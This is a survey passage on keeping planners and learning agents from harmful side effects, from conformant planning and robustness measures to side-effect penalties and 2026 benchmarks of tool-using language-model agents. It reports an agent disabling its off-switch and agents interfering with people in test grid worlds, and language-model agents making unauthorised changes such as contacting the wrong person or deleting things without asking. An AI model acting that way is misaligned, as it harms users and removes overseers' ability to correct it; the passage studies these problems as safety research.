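Sometimes the robot cannot look, or looking would use too many resources. A conformant planner then searches for one sequence of actions that works from every possible initial state. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines a conformant plan for a problem P as a sequence of actions that solves P/*s* for every possible initial state *s*, where P/*s* is the ordinary planning problem that starts in *s*.

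Kakas and colleagues give the example of a patient with an unknown blood type. One vaccine protects people with type O and another protects everybody else, so the safe plan is to inject both.

Suppose the owner of the freezer knows only that the cable is in B or in D. Under the closed-world assumption, this sentence led to a contradiction, but a conformant planner treats it as describing two possible initial states. The short route switches the freezer off if the cable is in B, and the long route does so if it is in D. No plan for reaching C keeps the freezer on in both states, so the planner correctly returns none. If the cable were instead either in B or coiled up in A, the long route would be safe in both states, and the robot could set off without knowing where the cable was.

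The planner cannot plan for each possible state separately, because an action it chooses for one state also has effects in the others. Smith and Weld's *Conformant Graphplan* (1998) illustrates this with two packages, one of which contains a bomb. Dunking a package in the toilet disarms any bomb inside it, so the planner can dunk both.

Now suppose that dunking a package clogs the toilet, so the other one can't be dunked. Each possible state has an easy solution, which is to dunk the package with the bomb. But dunking the first package when the bomb is in the second leaves the bomb armed and the toilet clogged, so no plan works in both states. Smith and Weld's planner therefore checks every action it chooses against all the other possible states.

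Conformant planning can also handle uncertain effects. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) requires a plan to reach the goal from every possible initial state, whichever of the possible effects its actions have. To enforce "always freezer-on", a planner would check the constraint on every trajectory that these initial states and effects allow, as with the outcome sets Γ(*s*, *a*) in the transfer proof.

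Planning with incomplete information takes more computation than ordinary planning. Twenty unknown facts can give more than a million possible initial states, and even checking whether a fairly short plan works is hard.

The owner no longer has to know which state is the real one, but the list must include it. An owner who writes "the cable is in B or in A" when it is in E will get a certificate for the long route, and the freezer will turn off.

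### Effects that the modeller only suspects

A conformant planner must find a plan that works under every listed possibility, so one far-fetched possibility can leave it without a plan. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, instead let the modeller list an action's possible preconditions and effects separately from its certain ones, and give the possible ones different weights.

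A model with *K* such annotations stands for 2ᴷ complete models, called its completions, one for each choice of which suspicions are true. The weight of an annotation is the modeller's estimate of the probability that it is true, or 1/2 if the modeller gives no estimate. Nguyen and colleagues treat the annotations as independent. To find the probability of a completion, one therefore multiplies the weights of the suspicions that are true in it by one minus the weight of each of the others. The robustness of a plan π is the total probability of the completions in which it works:

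R(π) = Σ Pr(D*ᵢ*), summed over the completions D*ᵢ* in which π reaches the goal

Suppose the owner is not sure that a robot driving over the cable would pull out the plug. The owner therefore changes the model so that entering B possibly, rather than certainly, switches the freezer off, with weight 1/2. The model then has two completions, each with probability 1/2.

Nguyen and colleagues define robustness for goals, but adding freezer-on to the goal has the same effect as "always freezer-on" because nothing in this model turns the freezer back on. The short route works only in the completion where the plug stays in, so its robustness is 1/2. The long route never enters B, so it works in both completions and its robustness is 1.

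Other suspicions lead to other values:

| What may switch the freezer off | Robustness through B | Robustness through D and E |
|---|---|---|
| entering B, weight 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| entering B, weight 1/2; the door between E and C, weight 1/10 | 1/2 | 9/10 |
| entering B and the door between E and C, both with the default weight 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| any move at all, as a single suspicion with weight 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

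In the third row, the default weight treats a vague worry about the fuse the same as a visible cable, so the long route scores no better. In the last row, the owner has attached the suspicion to the general action *move*. Either every move switches the freezer off or none does, so the route makes no difference.

A possible precondition can represent the empty tank in the generator example. Suppose the model records that there is no petrol, and the owner assigns a weight of 9/10 to the generator needing petrol to start. In that case, the plan to start the generator and then cut the mains has a robustness of only 1/10.

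The weights describe the modeller's uncertainty rather than random events. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a robot whose gripper may have an internal fault. A faulty gripper fails on every heavy ball and a working one picks up all of them, so trying again does not help. A fuse that trips on some days but not others would need a random effect instead.

Nguyen and colleagues find robust plans by representing each suspicion as a hidden fact that never changes, such as "driving over this cable pulls out the plug". This turns uncertainty about the effects of actions into uncertainty about the initial state, which a probabilistic conformant planner can handle. They prove that a plan has at least a given robustness if and only if its translation reaches the goal with at least that probability.

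In one test, robots had to load heavy containers onto trucks. Each manufacturer's robots had a 0.7 probability of being unable to do this, so a plan that tries robots from *k* manufacturers succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is the plan's robustness. With five manufacturers to choose from, the planner needed 48 actions for a robustness target of 0.3 and 66 actions for any target from 0.4 to 0.8. No plan could have reached 0.9, because trying all five manufacturers gives a robustness of only about 0.83.

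Backup actions help in this test because a second robot may succeed where the first one failed. But once an "always" constraint is violated, as when the freezer goes off, no later action can satisfy it, so adding actions to the end never makes the plan more robust. The planner has to avoid the dangerous step or take precautions before it.

*Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (2017) presents PISA, a planner that uses the robustness measure to guide its search. In most of the domains tested, PISA produced better plans and ran faster than another planner for incomplete models.

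A faster planner does not make the list of suspicions more complete. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the real model is one of the completions. If the owner has never thought about the fuse, the first row of the table applies, and the long route has a robustness of 1 even if the door trips the fuse every time.

### Inferring a missing predicate from demonstrations

A modeller can annotate an action only with predicates that the model already has. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) addresses models that lack a predicate altogether. In its example, a robot delivers objects from a 3D printer. A freshly printed object is hot and needs coolant before delivery, but the robot's model has no fluent for temperature, so the robot treats hot and cold objects the same way.

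The robot learns about the missing predicate from a human teacher, who knows the complete model and always demonstrates the shortest plan. When an object is hot, the teacher applies coolant to it before delivering it, although delivery alone would be enough according to the robot's model. Leaving a predicate out of a model removes preconditions, which can make goals easier to reach but never harder. So if the teacher takes more steps than the robot's model requires, the model must be missing something.

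The method then searches for the smallest repair that explains the demonstrations. It creates a new predicate, adds it to the preconditions or effects of various actions, and tests each resulting model. A model passes if all the demonstrated plans can be carried out, reach their goals and are as short as possible. If several models pass, the robot looks for the plan most likely to succeed across all of them, using a translation similar to that of Nguyen and colleagues.

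Sharma and colleagues tested this on two domains after removing one, two or three predicates. Planning with the incomplete models failed on all 134 test problems they report. After the models were repaired with a version of the search that processes one demonstration at a time, all 134 plans succeeded and were on average at most 1.25 actions longer than necessary.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Sharma and colleagues supplied enough demonstrations for the plans to succeed in every test. The experiment does show that two to six demonstrations per model were enough. They also removed only predicates that were false in the initial state, which makes the search easier. Even so, with three predicates missing from a planetary rover domain, the search went through more than a million models and took about seven hours.

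In the freezer problem, suppose the robot's model represents only the robot's position, and the owner demonstrates the long route. The robot would have gone through B, so it notices the discrepancy. One small repair adds a predicate that must be true of any room the robot enters, and makes it true of D, E and C. Another requires the predicate to be true of any room the robot leaves, and makes it true of A, D and E.

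Both repairs explain why the owner did not go through B to C. But the first forbids the robot to enter B, while the second lets it enter but not leave. If the owner later asks the robot to go to B, it may well go in, because the method searches for the plan most likely to reach the goal and does not require that plan to be safe under every candidate model.

The robot also learns only when the demonstration looks wasteful. If there were a door between D and C, the owner's route through D would take two moves, the same as the route through B, and the robot would have no evidence that its model is wrong.

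Unlike the methods above, this one relaxes the assumption of a complete vocabulary, but it requires deterministic actions that the robot knows by name and a teacher who already has the complete model. An owner who does not know about the faulty fuse will demonstrate the route through E. Sharma and colleagues also assume that the missing predicate does not appear in the goal, so the method is not meant for a robot that has to achieve or protect a condition its model cannot express.

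### Learning effects from recorded executions

A robot can learn effects that its owner doesn't know about from records of what happened. Sharma and colleagues point out that methods for learning action models commonly assume complete knowledge of the state space. In 2017, Roni Stern and Brendan Juba showed that under this assumption a robot can learn a model that never overstates what its actions can do.

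Each record contains the value of every fluent before an action, the action itself, and the value of every fluent afterwards. For each action, the learning rule is:

- Preconditions: everything that was true before the action in all its records, including negative facts such as "there is no cable in D".
- Effects: everything that was false before the action and true after it in at least one record.

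The learned model leaves out any action for which there are no records.

The rule is safe if actions are deterministic and have no conditional effects. If a fluent F was true before the action in some records and false in others, the records show what the action does to F in both cases. If F always had the same value beforehand, the records cover only that case, but the rule makes that value a precondition, so the planner can't use the action in the other case. The learned model therefore correctly predicts the value of every fluent after any action it allows.

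Suppose the owner steers the robot along the long route once by remote control and records all eleven facts at each step. The learned model contains three moves, so the planner can repeat the route. It cannot send the robot into B, because the model contains no such move, even though nobody has described what the cable does.

If the door between E and C trips the fuse, the last record shows the freezer switching off. The learned model then includes this effect, which the owner never suspected, and the planner rejects the route because of the constraint.

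The drawback is that the robot is often too cautious at first. The cable was in B in all three records, so the learned model allows the move from A to D only while the cable is in B. If the owner tidies the cable away, the robot cannot leave A until there is a new record. More records remove these unnecessary preconditions, and Stern and Juba analyse how many records the robot needs before it can solve most of the problems it is likely to meet.

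In 2021, Juba, Hai Le and Stern extended the method to general descriptions such as move(*x*, *y*), so that a record of one move also provides information about others. If the fuse has no fault, applying the rule to the three records of the long route gives a move whose preconditions include that the freezer is on and that there is no cable in *y*. TCORE derived these same conditions from the modeller's list of effects, but here they come from observation alone.

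Conditional effects can make the method unsafe, though. Suppose the door trips the fuse only when the oven and the dishwasher are both running. In one record, the robot uses the door with only the oven on, and in another, with only the dishwasher on. Neither record shows an effect on the freezer. Both appliances change between the two records, so neither is tested separately, yet the rule drops both from the preconditions. The learned model therefore allows the robot to use the door while both are running.

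A missing fluent causes a similar error. If the fuse trips only when the oven is on, but the records omit the oven and were made while it was off, the planner will certify the route even when the oven is on. If nobody recorded whether the freezer was on, the learned model contains nothing about the freezer. Learning replaces the modeller's list of effects with observations, but somebody still has to choose what to observe.

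### Checking the plan during execution

None of these methods handles the case where the cleaner moves the cable after planning has finished. To notice the change, the robot has to compare the world with its expectations while it acts. Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson described such a system for STRIPS in 1972.

For each point in a plan, their system works out what must be true there for the rest of the plan to succeed. These facts, called a kernel, are the ones that the remaining actions and the goal require but that the remaining actions do not bring about. During execution, the system finds the latest point in the plan whose kernel is true and continues from there. The robot can therefore skip steps that have become unnecessary and repeat steps that failed. If no kernel is true, it needs a new plan.

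Kernels contain only what the actions and the goal require, so in the original freezer problem they include nothing about the freezer. But if TCORE has compiled "always freezer-on" into the preconditions of each move, the kernel at the start of the long route also includes the four facts obtained by regression: the freezer is on, and there is no cable in D, E or C.

If a person moves the cable from B to D before the robot sets off, this kernel becomes false. The robot then makes a new plan and can safely go through B, but only if it can see the cable in D. Otherwise its description still contains no cable there, and the kernel still appears true.

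ModelPlex, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's method for deriving run-time tests from verified models, checks whether the last step fitted the model. It can also test a command before the machine carries it out, to see whether the verified controller could have issued it. A third test checks whether the machine would stay safe even if its motion deviated from the model by up to a fixed amount. This test can trigger the fail-safe action before anything has gone wrong, as long as the real deviation stays within that amount and shows up in the variables the monitor measures.

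The fail-safe action must itself be safe. A robot in a doorway that sees a cable ahead can simply stop. But if a robot has cut the mains and then notices that the generator is not running, stopping would leave the freezer without power, so it has to switch the mains back on.

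## Penalties for side effects, from 2016

Every safety constraint described so far has depended on someone naming what to protect, such as a freezer, a file or a block. From 2016, machine learning researchers tried to avoid this requirement by discouraging an agent from changing anything it did not need to change.

### From listed harms to change in general

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to anticipate every such disruption. If an objective mentions only one aspect of a large environment, the agent may seriously damage the rest for a tiny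 gain in the task.

The designer wants something closer to "move the box, and avoid side effects as far as possible". Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of a place may reflect people's preferences. They also hope a remedy for one task will carry over to others, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

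"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests in a footnote that the problem of avoiding side effects is related to the frame problem. Both involve avoiding a long list of things that stay the same. Here, the designer wants to tell an agent to leave most facts unchanged without naming each one. The agent can follow this instruction only if it can predict what its actions will change, so it still needs an answer to the frame problem.

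The simplest penalty is the distance between the present state and the initial state. But an agent with this penalty would also resist changes that people make. One could instead compare the present state with what would have happened if the agent had stood still, although standing still is not always harmless, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also warn that such penalties may depend heavily on how the state is represented. For example, a spinning fan changes constantly if the state records the position of its blades, but not if it records only that the fan is on.

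Weld and Etzioni's restore constraints were a forerunner of this idea. They required an agent to put things back, but only the things on a list.

The later methods use Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions, the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each step. The agent looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. In this total, a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

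### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

r(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) − β · d(*sₜ₊₁*; *s*′*ₜ₊₁*)

Here *s*′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is the penalty's weight. With a suitable β, the agent will take a short detour around a vase but still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

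One possible measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Its drawback is that it reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead adds up everything that has become harder to reach:

d(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum covers every state *x* in the state set S, and R(*s*; *x*) is the reachability of *x* from *s*. When actions are deterministic, undiscounted R is 1 if the agent can ever get from *s* to *x* and 0 otherwise, while discounted R is γᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps on the shortest path from *s* to *x*.

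The freezer problem has ten states if the cable stays in B, because the robot can be in any of five rooms with the freezer on or off. The baseline is inaction in A, from which the robot can reach nine states, all except the one with the robot in B and the freezer on. After the route through B, it can reach only the five states with the freezer off. It has lost four states out of ten, so the penalty is 0.4. After the long route, it can still reach all nine.

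| Final state | States within reach | Penalty, undiscounted | Penalty, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A after doing nothing (baseline) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| In C after the route through B | 5 | 0.4 | 0.394 |
| In C after the long route | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |

The penalty has the same effect as "always freezer-on", without anyone having written that constraint. But if the model has no variable for the freezer, only five states are left, and the robot can reach each one from any other. Both routes then score 0, so the robot takes the shorter one, through B.

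The penalty also replaces a prohibition with a trade-off. Suppose each move reduces the reward by 1 and the episode ends in C. The short route saves one move but incurs a penalty of 0.4β after each of its two moves, so the robot takes the long route only if β is greater than 1.25. PDDL3's preferences had the same weakness.

A penalty for irreversible change can also permit more than a restore constraint does. If the robot could restart the freezer with a switch in B, it could always reach every state, so the undiscounted penalty for the short route would be 0 even if the robot never pressed the switch. But restore(freezer-on) would require the robot to press it before finishing.

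The size of the penalty depends on how finely the model divides up the world. Suppose the model included nine temperature settings for a running freezer, which the robot could change from any room. There would be fifty states, and the route through B would put thirty-six of them out of reach. The penalty would rise from 0.4 to 0.72, although the owner would lose the same food. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, which would again require human input.

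### Choosing a baseline

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot is also penalised for changes that other people make. If a cleaner came to unplug the freezer for defrosting, for example, the robot could avoid the penalty by stopping the cleaner. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and test for it with Sushi, a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer and the robot can take the dish off the belt on its way to a goal.

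The inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the robot has no reason to interfere, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. However, the baseline causes a different problem, called offsetting. In the Vase environment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline. The agent can collect the reward and then avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

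The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step only. The agent then receives one penalty for saving the vase. To account for delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the method also predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

A third environment, Box, tests for irreversible damage. The shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, while a slightly longer path leaves it movable. Krakovna and colleagues scored the wanted behaviour as 1 and the unwanted behaviour as 0, and averaged the results over twenty runs. These are the scores for discounted relative reachability:

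| Environment | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

In Sushi and Vase, a badly chosen baseline was much worse than no penalty. In Box, the simpler measure of whether the agent could return to the baseline scored 0 with every baseline, because pushing the box in either direction is irreversible.

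The agents in these experiments learned by trial and error and computed reachability from the transitions they had seen, so they depended less on a modeller's list of effects. An agent that trained in the real house could discover the faulty fuse by tripping it, if its state showed whether the freezer was on. But the experiments used a perfect model of the environment to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing.

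Krakovna and colleagues also tuned β separately for each penalty and environment. They tried eight values and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true criterion, which the agent could not observe. This is reasonable for comparing penalties, but a designer who does not know which side effects matter could not choose β this way.

They describe the environments as a proof of concept. Computing the exact measure requires the reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical in anything larger than a grid world. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling the coffee itself.

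### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, ask how an action affects the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They represent these goals by auxiliary reward functions *R*₁, …, *Rₙ*. Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the highest expected discounted total of *Rᵢ* that the agent can obtain after taking action *a* in state *s*. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty and the adjusted reward are:

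Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ*ᵢ* |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ · Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

Scale(*s*) is the sum of the Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅), and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty compares each action with ∅, so it uses a stepwise inaction baseline.

In the freezer example, with γ = 0.996 and a single auxiliary reward of 1 for each step that starts with the freezer on, staying in A is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Moving into B is worth only 1, because the freezer is off from the next step onwards. The penalty is 249, which becomes 0.996 after scaling. With λ = 0.67, the weighted penalty is about 0.67 for moving into B and zero for moving into D. If reaching C is worth 1, the long route is clearly better.

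This example still refers explicitly to the freezer. Turner and colleagues instead gave every state a random value between 0 and 1 for each auxiliary reward. Entering B would make every state with the freezer on unreachable, so the attainable total would change for many of these random rewards. The idea is that an agent that remains able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably remain able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. In one test environment, five random rewards were enough to produce the wanted behaviour, although one might have expected to need an enormous number.

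Adding more random rewards does not help if the model has no variable for the freezer, because each reward assigns values only to states of the model.

The penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases. Suppose an agent predicts that its designers will switch it off. Disabling the off-switch would increase what the agent can achieve under almost every reward function, so a penalty for decreases alone would not discourage the agent from doing so.

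Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five grid worlds:

- Options: the agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner.
- Damage: the agent can bump into a person.
- Correction: the agent can disable its off-switch.
- Offset: the agent can rescue a vase and then put it back in danger.
- Interference: the agent can stop a pallet on its way to a person.

An agent that used the full method, had a perfect model of its environment and planned nine steps ahead achieved the best outcome in all five tests. A standard learning agent did so only in Offset and Interference. Relative reachability failed in Correction and Offset when it used an inaction baseline and penalized only decreases. Turner and colleagues attribute the failures to these two design choices and expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with their own choices instead.

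A version without a model of the environment failed in Correction, where the agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps. Because the agent can still act after doing nothing for one step, a single-step comparison leaves out most of the difference between disabling the switch and being shut down. For an auxiliary reward of 1 per active step, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250.

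The weight λ again sets the balance between caution and usefulness. When λ was greater than 1, the agent never finished a task by reaching the goal, because doing so ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary total to zero. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Unlike the search for the best β, this does not require knowing the side effects in advance, but the designer still has to decide when to stop lowering λ.

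### Asking which features may change

A penalty for change treats wanted and unwanted changes alike, so in 2018 Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed an agent that asks its user before changing something the user might care about. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes how the agent works.

The agent's model divides the state into features and records which ones the user might not want changed. The agent first assumes that it must not change any of these uncertain features. If it finds a policy that meets this restriction, it carries it out without asking. Otherwise it asks the user which features it may change, and plans again with the answers. Because a user will answer only a limited number of questions, the agent chooses which features to ask about by minimising regret, the loss compared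 with what it could have achieved if it had known the user's wishes. A later version from 2020 detects when side effects are unavoidable and then stops.

In the freezer problem, the long route leaves freezer-on unchanged, so the robot takes it without asking. If somebody locks the door between D and E, the robot has to ask whether it may switch off the freezer. The owner does not need to foresee this, because the feature is locked by default. Forgetting to write a constraint for a feature leaves it unprotected, whereas forgetting to mark a feature as free to change leads only to an unnecessary question.

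But the agent can ask only about features in its model. An agent with no freezer variable would take the route through B without asking. An agent with a freezer variable but no record of the faulty fuse would also use the door between E and C without asking, because it would predict that the freezer stays on.

### Learning from feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues consider an agent that has no prior knowledge of its side effects. They define a negative side effect as an undesired, unmodeled effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones, which is narrower than the usual meaning of "side effect". Their first example is a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model doesn't include the effect on the rug.

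The agent collects feedback about the penalty for actions in various states, trains a statistical model to predict the penalty elsewhere, and then plans again to keep the predicted penalty low. The task has priority, so a number called the slack limits how much worse the agent may perform at it to avoid side effects. To find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, one can solve the task with and without the harmful actions and compare the solutions. In the freezer problem, these take two and three moves, so the slack is one move. If the owner allowed less, the robot would go through B. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical.

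They compared several kinds of feedback, with an oracle standing in for the person:

- Random queries: the agent picks states and actions at random and learns the exact penalty for each.
- Approval: the person accepts or rejects randomly chosen actions.
- Corrections: the person watches the agent, stops it before a bad action and names a better one.
- Demonstrations: the person performs the task, and the agent assumes that any action of its own that differs is harmful.

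The agent could also explore by itself and receive penalties directly.

The tests used five box-pushing problems and five driving problems, all on 15-by-15 grids. Pushing the box over one type of surface incurred a penalty of 10, and pushing it over another incurred a penalty of 5. In the driving problems, driving fast through a puddle incurred a penalty of 5, or 10 if pedestrians were nearby.

Corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval, which rejects every harmful action, reduced the penalty considerably with 500 samples. Demonstrations did not always help, even in larger numbers, because they contain no information about states the person never visits. The slack needed to avoid the side effects was typically at most 15% of the cost of the task.

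### Whether feedback escapes the vocabulary limit

In these tests, the learning model's features included the type of surface or the presence of puddles and pedestrians. Saisubramanian and colleagues then removed these features, because a designer might include only what the task requires. In box-pushing, the model could then predict the penalty only from whether the agent was pushing the box. Both learning and the avoidance of side effects got worse.

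This happened because the feedback now seemed contradictory. Suppose a quarter of the pushes in the training data cross a surface with a penalty of 10 and the rest cross bare floor, which has no penalty. The best prediction from the one remaining feature is a penalty of 2.5 for every push, so the agent has no reason to go around the rug.

Feedback attaches labels to the states and actions that the agent can already distinguish. This can be enough even when the harm is missing from the model. A robot whose model contains only its position could learn from one correction not to enter B, which would protect the freezer as long as the cable stayed there. The owner could likewise teach it to avoid the door with the faulty fuse, even without knowing why the freezer goes off. But if the cable is sometimes in B and sometimes in D, entering B is only harmful on some days, and the robot cannot learn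 which days without a feature for the cable.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, draw a related distinction between observing an effect and recognising it as undesirable. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that scratches are bad. Feedback can supply that information, but it does not give the robot a sensor for scratches. One of their real examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

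Later work extends feedback to harms that build up over time. A passenger may not mind if a car splashes through a puddle once, but object if it does so constantly. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues learn a small automaton that reads a whole trajectory and predicts how severe the side effect is. The automaton can keep a count that the agent's own state lacks, so the method doesn't need a fluent that records the history. However, the problem definition must still supply the automaton's inputs, which are high-level propositions such as "high speed" and "puddle with pedestrians", and the function that determines when each is true.

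In Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein's other remedy, a person changes the environment, so the remedy does not depend on the agent's vocabulary. The agent shows the person a few examples of how it performs the task. The person estimates the harm and chooses a modification worth making, such as putting a protective sheet over the rug. The agent then plans again.

The box-pushing tests had 24 possible modifications, and after at most five examples the person's stand-in found one that avoided the side effects without changing the agent's behaviour. Learning from feedback failed on the same problems, partly because the agent's state lacked the relevant features. The equivalent for the freezer would be to hang the cable on the wall. This would protect the freezer whatever the robot's model contains, but somebody has to know that the cable is the problem and be able to move it.

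### What happens when an objective omits something

Amodei and colleagues argued informally that an agent may sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this claim. Their model rests on these assumptions:

- A state consists of *L* numbers, called attributes, each measuring something that a person values. The person's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
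- A state *s* is feasible if C(*s*) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The attributes therefore compete for limited resources.
- Each attribute *i* has a lower bound *bᵢ*.
- The robot's objective is continuous and strictly increasing, but depends on only *J* < *L* of the attributes.
- The robot keeps improving its objective until it approaches the highest feasible value, or without limit if there is no highest value.

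The theorem also requires that, for every level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* be compact, that is, closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then for every *u*, every such objective and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that if *bₖ* < *B*, the robot's optimisation eventually brings the person's utility down to *u* or below. Since *u* can be any number, the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

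The proof starts from the states acceptable to the person, which are the feasible states with utility of at least *u*. Compactness guarantees that one of these is best for the robot's objective. From there, the robot can improve its objective further by lowering the omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. The objective's highest value is therefore reached only outside the acceptable states, and a robot that gets close enough to that value has to leave them.

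Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. The example has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a utility of 16, and that none can fall below zero. A system that maximises only the first two ends with about 7.1 each for those and zero for the others, a utility of about 14.1. On the way, all four may reach 5, for a utility of 20, so an early improvement is poor evidence that the objective is good enough.

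They also prove the converse, that if the compactness condition fails, a robot can fully optimise some incomplete objective without the guaranteed loss.

The theorem applies to open-ended optimisation, so it does not show that every plan with an incomplete goal does damage. In the freezer problem, the robot stops when it reaches C, and the worst that can happen to the freezer is that it is off. A service that runs for years and always seeks more revenue fits the theorem's assumptions better.

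One of the remedies in the same work gives some theoretical support to penalties for side effects. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its initial value, and its objective is the person's utility with those values filled in, every gain in the objective is an equal gain in utility. But to keep the omitted attributes constant, the robot must be able to detect what would change them. An attribute missing from the objective can still be in the model, like the freezer in the ten-state example, but if it is missing from both, this remedy is not available. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to be hard to protect a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

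Their other remedy is to let the person replace the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case, this guarantees nothing better than switching the robot off immediately, because the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain before the next update. If the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough, the person can guarantee improvement by always choosing the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state under further conditions on the shapes of U and C, but the person must still know which attributes matter.

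### Tests and extensions in 2026

Most of the experiments above used small grids with one or two possible side effects. More recent work addresses the practical problems of choosing the penalty's weight and recognising side effects when an agent works with ordinary software.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by replacing the auxiliary Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions, so the designer does not have to compute what the agent could achieve under each auxiliary reward. It also adjusts λ while the agent is running, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that keep the frequency of errors close to a chosen target. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes that holds after a finite number of steps.

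This improves on choosing λ by hand, but a low rate of harm is a weaker guarantee than "always freezer-on". The calibration also needs a signal that an undesirable outcome has occurred. If nobody checks the freezer, the calculation omits its failures, and the measured rate can stay on target even when food has thawed.

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as programs that send email or edit a calendar. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often they do something the user did not authorise. Its benchmark contains 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, and a fixed program checks the record of each run for both success and unauthorised actions. Eleven frontier models each attempted every task once, giving 2,211 runs. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did unauthorised damage, such as changing the wrong object or contacting the wrong person. Among the runs that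 achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also included unauthorised changes, which a test of success alone would have missed.

Violations were most common with ambiguous requests, occurring in 38.8% of runs, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other kinds of trap. They were also about twice as common in tasks that had interdependent objects or involved several tools as in tasks with independent objects.

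These results show that the problem from 2016 persists in much more capable systems, but they do not show whether a penalty would prevent it. Relative reachability would probably be a poor fit for errors like these. Suppose there are *n* possible recipients, and the state records who has received a certain email. Nobody can unsend it, so sending it to one person puts half of the 2ⁿ states out of reach, and the penalty is 0.5 whether or not that person is the right recipient. A high weight on the penalty would make the agent reluctant to send any email, and a low weight would not stop it from choosing the wrong address when the request is ambiguous. Asking the user, as in Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method, seems more promising here.

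*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) goes back to describing effects explicitly. Its motivation is that small open language models delete things without asking and repeat changes they have already made. Its benchmark, EffectWorld, declares what each tool call does. A program can replay a run and use these declarations to check whether it was safe, without human labels or another model as a judge.

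Training one model, Qwen3-4B, on data from this benchmark raised its task success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task. The rate rose from 52% to 81% on a separate set with new kinds of task and distracting extra tools, and from 74% to 83% in an unfamiliar online-shopping setting. These figures measure task success, not how much harmful side effects declined.

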